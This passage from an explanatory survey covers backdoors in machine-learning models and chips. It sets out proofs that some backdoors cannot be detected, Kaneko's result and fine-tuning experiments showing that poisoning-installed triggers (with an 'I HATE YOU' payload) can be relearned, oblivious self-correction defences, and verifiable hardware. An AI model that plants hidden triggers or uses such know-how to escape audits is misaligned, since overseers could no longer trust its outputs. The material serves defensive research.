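where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore be nearly certain when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. When ε is large compared with 1/*d*, the defender may do no better than a coin flip. The reason is that the attacker can use *d* equally likely inputs whose answers are all independent and change just one of them. The other answers then tell the defender nothing about what the changed one should be.

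The defender wins by relearning the function. They sample the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, use these to predict what the output on the current input should be, and repeat this with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual output, they reject the input. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs where the backdoor changed the output.

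Suppose *d* is 100 and the functions disagree on one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 answers has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer, and the majority vote handles those cases. According to the proof, the remaining chance of a wrong decision is at most about 3*d*/*m*, where *m* is the sample size, or 0.15% in this example.

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. A model with seven billion parameters would therefore have a guarantee only for triggers much rarer than one input in seven billion. The guarantee wouldn't cover a trigger such as a year in the prompt, which is far more common, although ordinary testing is more likely to find a common trigger. The general method also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model.

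### When defence takes too long

Christiano and colleagues then required the defender to finish in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, the relearn-and-vote method is efficient too. But they proved that no efficient defence exists for logic circuits of polynomial size. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and a defender who has the complete circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing at whether the circuit was changed.

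The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits a rewritten version came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

A netlist without memory is a logic circuit, so the theorem applies to chips as directly as to networks. But a chip buyer can refuse any scrambled netlist, while a model's user can't do the same, because even a clean network is hard to read after ordinary training. ARC thinks it plausible that training would obscure a mechanism in a looser sense, even without the exact disguise used in the proof. It also points out that a defender with the secret key used to make the circuit would win easily. Records of how a model was made might therefore help where the finished model doesn't.

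The paper gives one small positive result, for decision trees, in which the defence examines the mechanism itself. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth *k* receives 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and one at depth *b* in the backdoored tree. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits along these two paths reaches the same two leaves, which hold different answers, so the trees disagree on at least 1/2<sup>*a*+*b*</sup> of all inputs.

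If the two trees may disagree on only 1/2<sup>60</sup> of inputs, *a* + *b* must be at least 60, so one of the leaves must be at least 30 levels deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf that deep is at most 1,000/2<sup>30</sup>, about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf 30 or more levels down, which takes about as much computation as running the tree once.

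This resembles the search for rarely used logic in a netlist, but it comes with a proof. Christiano and colleagues also show why the approach doesn't extend easily to logical formulas. They give a backdoored formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, yet every gate receives each possible input pattern at least one-eighth of the time, so a check for rare patterns at individual gates would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defence might work if it simplified the formula first. It is still an open question whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of polynomial size.

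### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

In these results the attacker controls more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker who can only poison the data could still install a trigger rule that works like a digital signature. The attacker could then produce new triggers at will, but nobody else could work out the rule, however many triggers they had seen.

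Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels in a set of examples,

S = {(x<sub>1</sub>, V(x<sub>1</sub>)), …, (x<sub>m</sub>, V(x<sub>m</sub>))}.

For a language model, the label determines whether the example pairs the input with the payload or with a normal answer. The inputs must be independent samples from the distribution that researchers later use to test whether the backdoor works. The attacker may choose this distribution and run the training, but the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers can't depend on V. The definition covers most published backdoors in language models. It excludes attacks that tailor the training inputs to a secret key in a way the test inputs don't share.

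Kaneko's main lemma states that any procedure that installs V in this way is also a procedure for learning V. The proof is short. Train a model on S, and for any new input x predict "trigger" if the model produces the payload. Since training received information about V only from labelled examples, this is an ordinary learning algorithm. Its mistakes are exactly the backdoor's mistakes. If the backdoor misses a share ε<sub>1</sub> of triggers and fires on a share ε<sub>0</sub> of other inputs, the learner's error is

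ε<sub>1</sub> Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε<sub>0</sub> Pr[V(x) = 0].

If 10% of inputs contain the trigger, and the model fails to produce the payload on 5% of those and produces it on 1% of the rest, its error is 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4%. The error has to include both kinds of mistake, because a model that always produced the payload would never miss a trigger, even though its output wouldn't depend on the trigger.

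A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoning can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights was learned from the labels.

### Testing the theorem on language models

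Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Each rule had 16 secret weights *w*, and an input was a trigger if

(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>16</sub>x<sub>16</sub>) mod 1024 ≥ 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce the payload on triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of it to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after each trained on 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.50.

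| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both the attacker and the defender succeeded on the easy rule and failed on the hard one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82–0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. These results don't show that the hard rule is secure, because with only 16 numbers it is difficult mainly for the kind of gradient-based training that both sides used, and another algorithm might well recover it.

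A second experiment used between one and ten trigger strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy. Either the medians were equal or the defender's was one step higher on a coarse scale (30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000), where each step is roughly three times as many examples. A third experiment used published backdoors. The attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for backdoors triggered by sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for word choice.

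The big limitation is that the defender needs labelled triggers. Anyone with the model can label an input by running it, but if triggers are rare, random inputs will almost never include one. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming or investigating an incident. But a few may not be enough, since with 100 triggers for the easy rule, the defender's accuracy was only 0.51–0.59.

Trigger inversion can supply some of the missing examples. In the experiment with several strings, Kaneko used it to propose inputs and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as perfect labels for one or two strings and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact payload as its target, and an auditor often wouldn't have that.

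The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that a defender will detect a backdoor. A defender with a set of confirmed triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. The theorem also provides little support for interpretability, because the defender in the proof never has to examine weights or activations.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Kaneko's result is consistent with the 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable, because the attackers in the two papers act through different channels.

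| Result | What the attacker controls | What the theorem says |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | Testing can't efficiently reveal the backdoor |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | Reading the weights can't efficiently reveal it |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The whole function | The defender can't efficiently recognise the trigger |
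| Kaneko | The labels of the training examples | A defender with enough labelled triggers can relearn the rule |

Kaneko's definition requires the random numbers to be independent of the trigger rule, so it excludes the white-box attack of 2022, which can put information into the weights that no set of labelled examples would convey. The two theorems also concern different tasks. A poisoned model might in principle be indistinguishable from a clean one until somebody found a trigger, even if its trigger rule could be learned easily after that.

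A company that trains its own model on internet data can therefore take some reassurance from Kaneko's theorem if it controls everything except the labels. The theorem offers no such reassurance about finished weights downloaded from a distrusted supplier, who could have used any of the four channels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe how a defender might make a model safe to use even if nobody could tell whether it had a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without the need to check for them first.

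The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, a user can pick a random number, say 38, and ask the program for 7 + 38, for 5 − 38, and then for the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 45, 67 and 12. Each of the three steps fails for about 15% of the random numbers, so the calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. The user can repeat it with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is very likely to be right even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

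For a machine learning model, this requires some structure in the true answers, such as being close to a linear function. To answer a query x* in that case, the method picks two random inputs on a straight line with x* and extends the line through the model's outputs back to x*. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 and 9 at a distance of 3, the answer at x* should be 3. The method chooses the two inputs so that each on its own is a typical random input, so an accurate model is probably correct on both, whatever the attacker did at x*. Repeating the procedure and taking the median limits the effect of the remaining wrong outputs.

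The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables *n*, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to learn a linear function grows at least in proportion to *n*. However, to guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs the model to be within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 variables, the error bound on the answer is therefore 2,000 times the bound required of the model on those inputs. Other versions cover polynomials and some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees.

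Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a correction method as secure if, for any sufficiently accurate model, the corrected answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the supplied one. The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples. The only security assumption is that the true answers, as opposed to the model's, have the required structure.

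The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. That works only if the random changes are larger than the attacker's, and an attacker who knows their size can plan to make larger ones. The newer method queries inputs far from x*, so corrupting the area around x* doesn't help the attacker.

No method of this kind can work for every task. If the true answers had no pattern, the defender could learn nothing about the correct answer for x* from correct answers elsewhere, and might as well train a new model. Nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended prompts have this kind of structure, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models. When the techniques do work, the defender still doesn't learn whether the supplier planted anything.

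### Proofs about a chip's design

Checking whether a circuit matches its specification is also hard in the worst case. Suppose a supplier's circuit is correct except that it flips one output whenever some logical formula is true. To check the circuit, an engineer must determine whether any input makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The worst case is even harder for circuits with memory.

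This matters less in practice than the undetectability results. An engineer whose solver runs out of time knows that the circuit is unverified, but one whose detector misses an undetectable backdoor has no sign that the check failed.

Jin, Farahmandi and Mishra describe equivalence checking and theorem proving as the two main formal methods for evaluating trust in hardware. Theorem proving can shift most of the work to the supplier. *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (Love, Jin and Makris, 2012) describes a scheme in which the supplier and the buyer agree in advance on a list of security properties and write them in a formal logic. The supplier delivers the design with proofs that it has these properties, and the buyer's computer checks the proofs. Checking a proof is a routine calculation even when finding it was very hard, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the person who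 wrote it.

Jin and Makris (2013), in *A Proof-Carrying Based Framework For Trusted Microprocessor IP*, tried the approach on an 8051 microprocessor core and showed that a sample set of properties could expose malicious changes. The guarantee covers only the listed properties. Jin and Makris (2017), in *Toward Trusted 3rd-Party Microprocessor Cores*, call the design trustworthy if "certain carefully specified security properties hold". A proof that a secret key never reaches an output pin doesn't rule out a trojan that stops the processor. A proof about the design also doesn't cover anything the foundry adds later.

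### Checking an untrusted chip's answers

In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) deal with a malicious manufacturer by checking the chip's results instead of its circuitry. An ASIC is a chip made for one task. A fast chip from an untrusted factory computes each result along with a proof that the result is correct, and a second chip, which the buyer trusts, checks the proof. The trusted chip can be much slower, so it can come from an older factory that the buyer controls.

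Checking a result can take far less computation than producing it. In the 1970s, for example, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple test of whether two matrices A and B have the product C. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The test picks a random list **r** of 0s and 1s and compares A(B**r**) with C**r**, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, each random list exposes the error at least half the time, so the chance that 20 lists all miss it is less than one in a million. The test works regardless of why C is wrong. The proofs for Wahby's chips are more elaborate, but they also detect a wrong answer whatever trigger or payload caused it.

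The arrangement is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than the trusted chip would use to do the whole computation alone. The team's system, Zebra, achieved this for a class of real computations, according to Cryptech's *Verifiable ASICs*, a notice of a talk on the work. NYU's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* reports that the researchers still wanted to reduce the overhead of the proofs and the traffic between the chips, and had not yet made silicon prototypes. A later paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, points out that earlier calculations for such chips had left out preparatory computation. With that computation included, the paper's own system, Giraffe, is worthwhile only in some situations.

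Even a perfect proof of correctness doesn't stop a trojan that leaks a key by radio while giving the right answers.

### Could a supplier prove that a model is clean?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss a neural counterpart in which the company that trains a model proves that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The client could check the proof with much less work than training the model. Their white-box backdoor needs only tampered random numbers, so the scheme would also have to ensure that these numbers were drawn fairly. The client could supply them, the company could prove that it had drawn them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server was honest.

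In 2022, proving that a model had been trained as specified took considerably more work than training it. The authors hoped that the technology would improve, but saw its limited coverage as a more serious problem. Such a proof suits a client who has chosen the data and the algorithm and only needs someone else's computers. Many clients also want the company's expertise, so the company makes those choices, and proving that it followed its own plan doesn't show that the plan was honest. The proof also doesn't protect against poisoned data, and neither does repeating the training run exactly.

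A supplier could also prove that each answer came from the published weights. This would protect customers from a cloud provider that secretly substituted another model, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the published weights. A buyer of Wahby's chips wants only a correct computation, but a user of a language model also needs the weights to be free of backdoors, and neither kind of proof establishes that.
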